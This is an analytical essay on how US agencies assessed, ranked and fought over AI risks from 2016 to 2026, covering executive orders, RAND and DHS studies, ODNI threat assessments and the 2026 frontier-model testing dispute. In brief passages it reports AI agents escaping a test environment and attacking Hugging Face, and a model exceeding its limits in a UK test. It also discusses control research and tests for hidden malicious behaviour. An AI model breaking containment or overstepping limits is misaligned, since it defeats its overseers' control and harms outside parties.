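Loss of control had moved a long way since 2016. The science council had said it should not drive policy, and seven years later the President had written it into a legal definition. The order did not assign it to anyone in the same way as the other two dangers, however. The assessment work went to these offices:

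| Office | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through its standards institute | Benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as cyber and biological ones; guidelines for red-team tests | 270 days |
| Energy | Tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats | 270 days |
| Homeland Security | Study of how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons | 180 days |
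| Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure | AI risks in their own sectors, reported to Homeland Security | 90 days, then yearly |
| Treasury | Public report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cyber risks | 150 days |
| Defense | Contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity | 120 days |
| Commerce, through its communications office | Risks and benefits of models that anyone can download | 270 days |
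| National security adviser and a deputy White House chief of staff | Draft national security memorandum on AI | 270 days |

The division sensibly follows expertise. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Treasury knows banks. But in the order's section on safety and security, Biden did not ask any department how likely an AI system was to evade human control, or how much harm would follow. The closest requirement was that companies report tests of self-replication. No office had to compare the completed studies and decide which danger was worst.

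In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (2024) combined the work on infrastructure in safety guidelines that drew on the sector assessments. The guidelines sorted the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or use. These categories were broad enough for both water and energy regulators to use. A pipeline operator could learn from the guidelines what to guard against, but not whether a cyberattack was more likely than a design fault.

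### Homeland Security on AI and weapons

The department's study of CBRN weapons came from a single office, which works on countering weapons of mass destruction. Its staff had to consult the Energy Department, the White House science office, AI companies and academics. They completed the 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department released it in June, according to MeriTalk.

Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes a warning that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making attackers better at devising and carrying out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Mary Ellen Callahan, the head of the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, told GZERO Media that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors", including malign ones.

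Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) noted that DHS still considered laboratory access a barrier to would-be attackers, along with knowledge, but saw cloud labs as a way around it. Customers of these labs can order experiments remotely, so someone might develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention. DHS also warned that gaps in American biological and chemical security rules would make AI's help more dangerous, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*.

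This account of causes is more detailed than anything in the order. AI gives the attacker knowledge, while poor regulation of laboratories and suppliers lets the attacker use it. The account implies that the government could reduce the danger without regulating AI, by tightening the rules on who can order dangerous materials. The order itself included a plan to screen purchases of synthetic DNA.

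The quoted warning gave no probability beyond the word "may." Biden had asked only about misuse, so the study was not meant to cover loss of control. As with an intelligence estimate, the terms of the assignment determined much of the answer. The study's recommendations were not binding, and one of them was to build consensus across agencies, which suggests that the staff did not think it existed yet.

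### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and the RAND assessment

In 2022, before Biden's order, Congress asked for a comparison of AI with other disasters. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They then had to add a strategy for such disasters to federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise. The Act's definition of global catastrophic risk covers events serious enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*).

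The department gave the work to a research centre run for it by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered the six dangers that the Act had singled out. They searched research databases for unclassified literature on each danger and summarised its findings on causes, likelihood, consequences and possible remedies. They did not survey the agencies or use secret intelligence, and noted that their results did not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion.

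Four of the six entries show how differently they had to treat AI:

| Danger | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions, among other things | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
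| Severe pandemic | Human behaviour is raising it | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on engineered ones or laboratory accidents |
| Supervolcano | About 1 in 15,000 each year | Clear evidence that such eruptions happen; gaps on timing and global effects |

The volcano figure of 1 in 15,000 per year comes to about 0.2 percent over the Act's 30 years. The government therefore had a usable estimate of the risk from an eruption, which nobody knows how to prevent, but not of the risk from AI.

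Willis and colleagues saw AI mainly as something that makes other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also thought it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to "human disempowerment". Their chart of the evidence shows AI's effects on existing risks separately from an "unaligned" general AI (one whose goals conflict with people's), so an official could accept the first and doubt the second. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk would probably rise in the coming decade, but they could not say with any confidence how much of the change would come from AI.

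Without firm evidence, an official might reasonably rank AI low until somebody demonstrates the danger, or high because nobody can rule out the worst outcomes. The RAND team leaned towards research first. It recommended plans and strategies where "adequate evidence" supported the assessment, but also advised governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. Governments already manage to plan for nuclear war, despite an estimate that runs from negligible to above 80 percent, because they know what the weapons do.

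The team's remedies for AI included developing safer systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and pausing development until safety rules existed. The team wrote "not applicable" for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, because nobody knew what form the catastrophe would take. FEMA mainly handles response and recovery, so if Allison and Halperin are right that organisations favour problems their own powers can address, it had little reason to press for more work on AI.

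Founders Pledge, a charity that had funded advocates of the Act, described the assessment as the basis for the department's own work. But the assessment was a contractor's summary of published research, and readers cannot tell from it whether FEMA and the Pentagon, for example, judged the AI threat alike.

### The 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce

On 24 October 2024, about three months after the deadline for a draft, Biden signed the national security memorandum that his order had called for. It warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if it adopted AI too slowly, and it instructed intelligence agencies to protect the American AI industry from foreign spies. This framing was close to the commission's in 2021. The memorandum also continued the 2023 safety work and filled a gap in it.

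The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed, became the main government contact for companies willing to have frontier models tested before and after release. It was to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to test whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities, either of which might lead to loss of control. The National Security Agency was to run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks.

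The memorandum is weak evidence of what the departments believed because it was a negotiated presidential decision. But it also required the institute to send the President something closer to an assessment, a summary of its test results, within 270 days. That deadline fell in July 2025, six months after Biden left office.

On 20 November the Commerce Department announced a taskforce to bring the testers together, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The safety institute chaired it. The first members were:

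- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the National Security Agency;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Homeland Security Department, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health, from the Department of Health and Human Services.

The first members of TRAINS were mostly bodies with technical staff. They did not include the State Department, the Treasury or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, all of which had sat on the 2016 subcommittee. The members were to develop new tests, carry out red-team exercises and write joint national security risk assessments. The announcement listed nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as subjects, and allowed for others. It did not list loss of control, although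 the body chairing TRAINS had orders to test for it.

TRAINS does not appear to have published a joint assessment before the Biden administration ended on 20 January 2025. It had existed for only two months, and it might have kept such a document secret. That winter, the safety institute and its British counterpart published tests of two companies' models, but the findings covered only those models and did not give the views of the wider American government. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

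### How far the agencies agreed by January 2025

The agencies' agreement varied across the four tests and was strongest on which risks to list. By 2024 official papers routinely named cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but only some included loss of control, depending on the author and the assignment. Some of the agreement arose because the President had named the dangers in 2023 and departments then studied the ones he named.

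The reports contain almost no estimates of likelihood or severity to compare. The clearest and oldest statement is in the cover letter to the 2016 report, where the President's science adviser and the chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. American intelligence analysts use that phrase to mean a 5 to 20 percent chance, though the two officials probably meant nothing so exact. They were also forecasting the technology's progress, not its harm. The RAND team had a legal mandate to estimate the odds of catastrophe where it credibly could, but it gave no figure for AI.

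The papers also disagreed about the causes of AI risk, or at least stressed different ones. The commission attributed the danger to a rival state, Homeland Security's weapons office attributed it to malicious people who took advantage of weak rules, and the 2023 order defined it by what a model could do. These accounts can all be true, but they lead to different remedies (faster American development, control of laboratories and suppliers, and testing of models), and no inter-agency paper of the period gave grounds for choosing between them.

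The agencies also did not publish a shared ranking of AI risks. The 2016 report had ranked superintelligence below existing problems, and the commission had put competition with China first. The 2023 order set a deadline for each department, but the deadlines are weak evidence of which danger mattered most, since some tasks take longer than others. A dispute over funding might have forced a ranking, but the order provided no new money for the Energy Department's testing tools and limited the department to "available appropriations", so nobody had to argue for moving money to AI from another danger.

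## Which AI dangers does each US agency put first?

President Trump revoked Biden's order and three days later signed his own, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. His officials then revised the government's list of AI dangers in June and again in July 2025. They kept cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction on the list, removed misinformation, and left loss of control mainly as a research problem.

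### What changed in 2025

In June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI stayed inside the department's standards agency and kept the institute's main work, testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also told it to search rival countries' models for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

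As a standard of evidence, "demonstrable" favours some dangers over others. A tester can show directly that a model finds and exploits a flaw in a program, but nobody can show in advance that a future model would escape human control on a scale that mattered. Testers can observe small steps in that direction, as UK AISI did when Mythos 5 exceeded its limits. Staff who follow the instruction will probably produce more evidence about misuse than about loss of control, even if they think the two equally serious.

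In July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which contains some 90 measures, most of them meant to speed up the building and use of AI. The plan says the most powerful models may soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and it assigns CAISI to test for them. It also calls for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The new administration therefore shared two of the three concerns given as examples in Biden's legal definition of a dangerous model. The third, a model's ability to evade human control, is not among the risks the plan names for testing.

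The plan did include research on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output. The drafters justified this research on practical grounds, arguing that developers often cannot predict what a model will do, which makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The science council had a similar worry in 2016 about systems that fail in unforeseen conditions. An official can support all of this research without believing that an AI system might one day resist being shut down.

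The plan instructed the standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. The plan still covered forged video and audio, mostly as a problem for courts that have to judge evidence.

### The intelligence agencies' annual assessments

US law requires the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress each year on worldwide threats. The resulting Annual Threat Assessment covers more subjects than an NIE, in less depth. It discusses drug cartels, missiles, terrorism and cyberattacks in a few dozen pages, with an emphasis on the coming year. It is meant to express the joint view of all the intelligence agencies, so it is the closest public equivalent to their collective ranking of AI against other dangers.

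ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) attributed a wide range of harms to AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compares three years' editions, lists among them the possible development of new chemical weapons and authoritarian governments' use of fake content and mass surveillance. ExecutiveGov (2024) also noted computer viruses made with AI and a warning that China, Russia and Iran might use generative AI to interfere in American elections. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, quoted a broader concern that AI and biotechnology were spreading so fast that it was hard for companies and governments to shape norms. This concern is about the speed of the technology and does not depend on a foreign adversary. Defense One's comparison includes no 2024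 warning about systems that escape human control.

A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) had no section on AI. ODNI organized that edition by perpetrator, starting with drug traffickers and terrorists and moving on to hostile states, and covered AI as a tool used by China and Russia. China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Its armed forces probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and enable attack networks. Russia was making deepfakes and had tried out AI-enabled equipment against drones in Ukraine. The passages on the two countries' AI do not mention loss of control. A system that nobody directs has no perpetrator, so this risk had no natural place in an assessment organized that way.

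ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) returns to arranging threats by type and gives AI about one of its 34 pages. Most of that page is about leadership in AI. It says that being first gives the United States an advantage, that China is the most capable competitor, and that advanced chips are a priority for both countries. The assessment also notes that armed forces have used AI in recent wars to influence targeting and speed up decisions.

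The 2026 edition never uses the phrase "loss of control", but two of its recommendations come close to the idea. ODNI called it essential that people "maintain control of the machines" and of how AI is used. It also wrote, about military and intelligence uses, that careful engineering must reduce the risk of AI autonomy before anyone deploys such systems widely. Neither recommendation describes how people might lose control, how likely that is or what would follow, so they cannot be compared with another agency's estimate under the second of the four tests.

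Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, went a little further than the written assessment when she presented it to the Senate on 18 March. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, spoke of keeping people in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people." She had told the senators that she was conveying the agencies' assessment and not her own opinions. But she introduced dozens of judgements in the speech by saying that the intelligence community "assesses" something, and she did not do so here. The remark may reflect a discussion among analysts that never reached the written text, or a speechwriter may have paraphrased the text's milder sentence about machines.

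The emphasis on the coming year may only partly explain why the analysts described no loss-of-control scenario. Some of them may expect serious loss of control only later, but they looked years ahead on other threats. They projected that the missiles able to threaten the country would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also gave a section to quantum computers, including a machine that could break current encryption and that no country has yet built. They explained that such a machine would expose financial, medical and government secrets, and said that the timing was unclear. A similar paragraph about an AI system that escaped its developers would have fitted the format.

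The restriction to foreign threats tends to exclude dangers that start in American laboratories, but it doesn't fully explain the gap either. A Chinese model that escaped from its developers would be a foreign threat, and the agencies have every reason to ask how carefully Chinese companies contain their systems. ODNI did consider accidents in biology, warning in the 2026 edition that advances in biotechnology could lead to the unintentional release of pathogens and discussing at length in the 2025 edition whether research in China caused the COVID-19 pandemic. It wrote nothing comparable about Chinese AI developers, which it discussed as competitors.

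The COVID-19 passage also shows that this kind of document can record disagreement. ODNI wrote that the CIA considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, and it also set out the other hypothesis. The 2026 edition records no separate agency views on AI. The agencies may all have agreed, but the AI page contains so few definite claims that they had little to dissent from.

AI is also missing from the "top concerns" for the American homeland in 2026, which were organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. The order of the document is poor evidence of what the analysts themselves feared most, because Gabbard told the senators that it followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy.

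### The agencies that defend networks and test models

The other agencies have published less that can be compared, but Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026) describes their duties. Horizon places technical experts in government and published the overview to help recruit for a new fellowship, so it had an interest in stressing how much work needed staff. The overview draws mainly on an executive order and a national security memorandum, both issued by the president that month. Some of the descriptions below are inferred from tasks the president assigned, which are indirect evidence of what an agency's own officials believe.

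The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects classified and military networks. Its AI Security Center has orders to help American companies guard their models against theft, including by distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. It can run joint red-team exercises with the companies, help vet their staff and strengthen the security of their data centres. Under these orders, a frontier model is above all a valuable possession that foreigners want to steal. The NSA also helps judge how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, so it must treat the model as a possible weapon too.

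The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends most civilian federal networks and advises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as water and energy. CISA cares most about whether a utility or an agency has repaired its software, and much less about whether a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent would exploit the flaw. Its remedies are orders to federal agencies to fix weaknesses faster, and AI tools for defenders. According to Horizon, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, which limits its influence on others' views. In 2024, the same department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction was worried about biological and chemical attackers, so even within Homeland Security there is no single leading AI danger.

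Horizon describes the Treasury's involvement in AI policy before Mythos as very limited, yet within months Bessent was among the most active officials on the subject. He called Mythos's abilities a "step function change", meaning a sudden jump rather than gradual progress. His first concern was banks, but he reportedly pushed for faster action on critical infrastructure in general. The June order gave the Treasury the job of organising a clearinghouse in which companies and infrastructure operators look for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first.

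CAISI has the broadest view of what models can do, because it tests models from many companies for several kinds of danger. Its mandate covers capabilities relevant to national security, including cyberattacks and biology, and it has also evaluated foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4. The export-control office, also in the Commerce Department, sees the danger in where chips and models end up. CAISI could find a model equally dangerous in American and Chinese hands, while the export-control office would treat the two cases as opposites.

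The Energy Department's laboratories hold information about nuclear weapons that CAISI's staff cannot publish or, in many cases, read. Three of them design or maintain the weapons, and they have classified facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and radiological threats, so they are an obvious place to test whether a model reveals dangerous knowledge. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said that Energy, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate how AI helps with such weapons. But most of the tasks that Energy received in June 2026 concern using AI, such as applying it to scientific and security missions and planning high-security computing centres. Energy therefore has to worry about a shortage of computing power as well as about weapons.

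Pentagon officials mainly fear adopting AI too slowly. Few official statements set priorities as plainly as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, which told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. The June memorandum also told the department to reform its purchasing so that it could adopt frontier models faster.

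The Pentagon also has some of the government's oldest rules on machines that act against their operators' wishes. Its directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and testing to reduce the chance that a failure leads a weapon to attack an unintended target. Such a failure is a concrete and limited form of loss of control, in a drone or a missile battery. The June memorandum ordered a review of the directive to keep up with AI's progress, which could make the military's rules on autonomy stricter or looser.

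The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it looks for harm to customers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC treats a company's conduct as the cause of such harm, and its remedy is a lawsuit or a binding order. Mass deaths from an engineered virus would be outside its authority, although it might be able to act on a company's false claims about its model's safety.

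The table sets these positions side by side.

| Agency | Main AI danger | Assumed cause | Evidence used | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, through ODNI | China overtakes the United States | A rival's talent, data and state funding | Intelligence on foreign programmes; AI in recent wars | Keep the lead; keep people in control |
| NSA | Theft of American models; attacks on military networks | Foreign spies and hackers | Red-team exercises; classified tests of hacking ability | Secure the companies and the networks |
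| Homeland Security, mainly CISA | Attacks on civilian agencies and infrastructure | Better-equipped attackers; unrepaired software | Risk assessments by sector | Faster repairs; AI tools for defenders |
| Treasury | Disruption of banks and payments | Models that find flaws faster than firms repair them | The abilities of Mythos | A shared effort to find and repair flaws |
| CAISI | Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons | What a model can do; hidden flaws in foreign models | Tests of models | Measurement; voluntary agreements |
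| Energy and its laboratories | Help with nuclear and other weapons; too little computing power | Weapons knowledge that reaches new people | Classified tests by weapons scientists | Testing; secure computing centres |
| Pentagon | Slow adoption; weapons that misfire | Rival armed forces and slow purchasing; malfunction | Military use; weapons tests | Faster purchasing; rules on human judgement |
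| FTC | Deception of consumers and harm to children | Companies' conduct | Company records and complaints | Lawsuits and orders |

Cyberattack comes closest to being a common danger, appearing in some form in four of the eight rows. Those four agencies would pass the first test on it, but they attribute it to different causes, such as a foreign spy, an unrepaired water plant or a capable model. Each cause calls for different spending. None of the eight agencies puts loss of control, in the broad sense, first.

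### Does an agency's mandate explain its view?

In the table, agencies worry about the dangers their legal duties cover, such as risks to banks for the Treasury and harm to consumers for the FTC. This is weaker evidence than it looks that duties shape an agency's fears, because such matches are as easy to find afterwards as the organisational interests in Halperin's and Allison's accounts. A better test is to look for cases in which an agency's view changed while its duties stayed the same, or in which its view came before its duties.

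ODNI prepared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 assessments under the same legal provision, and foreign interference in American elections falls well within a mandate to report on foreign threats. Intelligence chiefs said much about AI's role in such interference in 2024, but Defense One observed that the subject was missing from both the report and the hearing in 2026. The 2026 report still lists disinformation among Russia's tools but does not connect it to AI.

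ODNI's own earlier forecast makes it hard to believe that the threat had receded. Its 2025 edition judged that Russia's influence operations would almost certainly grow in sophistication and volume, and that China would probably feel bolder as AI helped it avoid detection. In the week of the 2026 hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, also complained that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level." Defense One reported the omission alongside the Trump administration's wider campaign against work on misinformation, which included closing a State Department office. That campaign explains the omission better than anything in the agencies' legal duties, though the evidence for this is the timing, not testimony from the analysts.

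The FTC also changed course under an unchanged law against deception, which did not settle whether fake reviews or excessive regulation was the greater danger. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The AI Action Plan then told the commission to review such cases for any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the commissioners set the Rytr order aside, partly on that ground. They also found that the original complaint had been legally weak, so politics may not fully explain the reversal.

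At the Treasury, by contrast, an official's alarm came before the wider mandate. Bessent and Powell summoned the bank chiefs in April 2026, two months before the President gave the department its new role in AI security. The Treasury was already responsible for protecting banks, which explains why Bessent began there but not why he went on to press for action on infrastructure outside finance.

Agencies' mandates themselves reflect earlier views of AI risk. The Trump administration gave CAISI its current duties because it thought the old institute had the wrong ones. The instruction to look for hidden malicious behaviour is a small example. Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own, wherever it was made. In 2025 the Commerce Department tied its concern about hidden malicious behaviour specifically to models from adversary countries. Later CAISI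 reports may therefore find such behaviour mostly in Chinese systems, and readers who don't know about the instruction could mistake this for a finding about the technology.

Which agencies have a say also depends on events. Horizon says the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were prominent in mid-2026 because frontier models had just transformed hacking. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a similar shock in biology soon, though many others doubt it. If he is right, the health and weapons offices would become the most prominent, and the government would appear to put a different AI danger first even if no agency had changed its views.

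An agency's duties therefore explain fairly well why it takes up a danger, but poorly why it drops one. Elections and fake reviews lost priority after a change of president, though the relevant laws were still in force. No agency has loss of control as a principal duty. CAISI could test for parts of it, and the Pentagon's research agency could fund work on control, but either could ignore it without failing at its main job. Judging by the survey that DiMolfetta reported, some officials privately rate the danger much higher than their agencies' documents suggest, but they have no obvious office through which to make that view official.

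## Why did US agencies clash over frontier models in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, several agencies made conflicting decisions about the same few AI models. The Treasury warned banks about Claude Mythos Preview while the NSA was using it. The Pentagon was trying to cut off Anthropic, the model's maker, and the Commerce Department later restricted the model's successors. Hardly any of the officials involved seem to have doubted that such models would be dangerous if hackers used them. They disagreed far more about who should test the models, who should control them and how much the public should learn.

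### From the bank meeting to the executive order

Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Regulators consider all the invited banks important to the stability of the financial system, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about that stability and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television but said the bankers were already in town that day, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

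The agencies' access to the model did not match their duties. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. The NSA was one of them, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported two days later that CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, did not have access, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. CISA got full access only around 10 June, and even then had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

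CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos in April, but it was also losing influence within the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, that month after four days. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that on 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, many of them on models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov.

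The announcement was online for less than a week, though CAISI continued testing models. On 11 May its web address led to an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The White House had asked CAISI to delete the announcement because it would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign, according to Gold in *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN report based on interviews with officials and people in the industry. The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources gave much the same explanation.

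Trump postponed signing the order in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Horizon mentions reports that the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, had intervened to delay an earlier version. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly did much of the drafting. The National Security Council's cyber staff apparently did not play a central role. The council's committees normally settle disputes between agencies, so this may help explain why the clash continued after the order.

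### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not say where the threshold lies, and it divides the work like this:

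| Task | Responsible | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the test and the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director; the President's science adviser; Commerce, through its standards agency |
| Decide whether a model is covered | Director of the NSA | National cyber director; science adviser; director of CISA; other Pentagon officials as appropriate |
| Design a voluntary scheme for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same offices as for the test |

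The standards agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. NIST is consulted on the test's design but has no role in the decision about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI.

Early descriptions blurred this division. Washington Technology listed NIST among the agencies that the NSA would consult on designations, which is not in the order's text. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described a group led by the NSA, although the order names the Treasury first and puts no agency in charge of the other two. But the firm was right on the more important point, that an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body makes the final decision.

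A developer that joins the voluntary scheme can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The developer can also help choose those partners. The order says this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Officials had other ways to press a company into joining. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs Commerce's export-control office, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

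### How a hacking test decides which risks count

Biden's order defined a dangerous model by three abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evading human control, and hacking. Trump's order keeps only hacking.

Suppose a company is about to release two models. The first is mediocre at hacking but can guide an untrained person through producing a dangerous virus. The second finds flaws in every major web browser but is useless in a biology laboratory. Unless the NSA sets the threshold very low, only the second can become a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test the first under its own agreement with the company, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would have no procedure for reviewing it together.

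Hacking tests are relevant to loss of control because a system usually needs hacking skills to break out of a closed test environment. OpenAI's agents used such skills in July when they escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But a hacking score does not measure whether a model will attack without being told to, and two models with the same score could differ in whether they stay within their limits. UK AISI learned about this aspect of Mythos 5 from how the model behaved during a test.

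Other parts of the order also assume a human attacker. They call for defences against "external threats" and tell the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, but prosecutors have much less basis for a case when nobody told the agent to attack.

A narrow test was defensible. Officials had recent and specific evidence about hacking from Mythos, and testers can measure whether a model breaks into a system far more easily than whether it would help start a pandemic. A broader test might also have taken much longer than 60 days to design. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which means protection against outside threats. But a process that measures only one danger cannot show how it compares with others. In a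 few years, an official may see that the list of covered models includes only those that are good at hacking and conclude that hacking is the main danger.

The White House narrowed the scheme further in August, when it told developers that the testing programme would exclude models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The danger of these models cannot explain the exclusion, because a government test before release would be more useful for them than for other models. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot recall it.

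### The memorandum for the national security agencies

Trump signed a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It is addressed to 15 officials, including the Secretary of State and the head of the government's personnel office, but not the Secretary of Commerce.

The memorandum rescinds the one Biden signed in October 2024, including its testing orders to CAISI's predecessor. CAISI kept the mandate the Commerce Department gave it in 2025 but lost its instructions from the President.

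The new memorandum gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to write standard methods for testing AI in national security work. They and the Pentagon also had to write a "joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance", in coordination with Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. The strategy was meant to keep the government's critical AI systems confidential, intact and available, so agencies could write it without discussing how likely an AI catastrophe is, although its title sounds like a shared assessment of the danger.

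The memorandum requires AI systems adopted by the national security agencies to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The next sentence requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which the armed forces depend. The two requirements address different fears. An official worried about a runaway system might want the developer to be able to shut it down remotely. Under the second requirement, that ability is a weakness because the developer could use it in wartime. The military could keep a shutdown switch of its own, but the memorandum focuses much more on the risk that a supplier will withdraw a model than on the risk that a model will not stop.

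Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but this passage closely matches the Pentagon's complaint about the company.

### A civilian tester or an intelligence agency?

The order was a win for Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Both had wanted security to count for more in model testing. About a week after the signing, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

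One argument for giving the NSA the lead on evaluations is that it has some of the government's best hackers and can work with secrets. A test built on unpatched software flaws would help attackers if it leaked, so there is good reason to classify at least part of it. CAISI had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold, and had trouble keeping a director. The NSA was already helping CAISI with evaluations, so it would have had some experience to build on.

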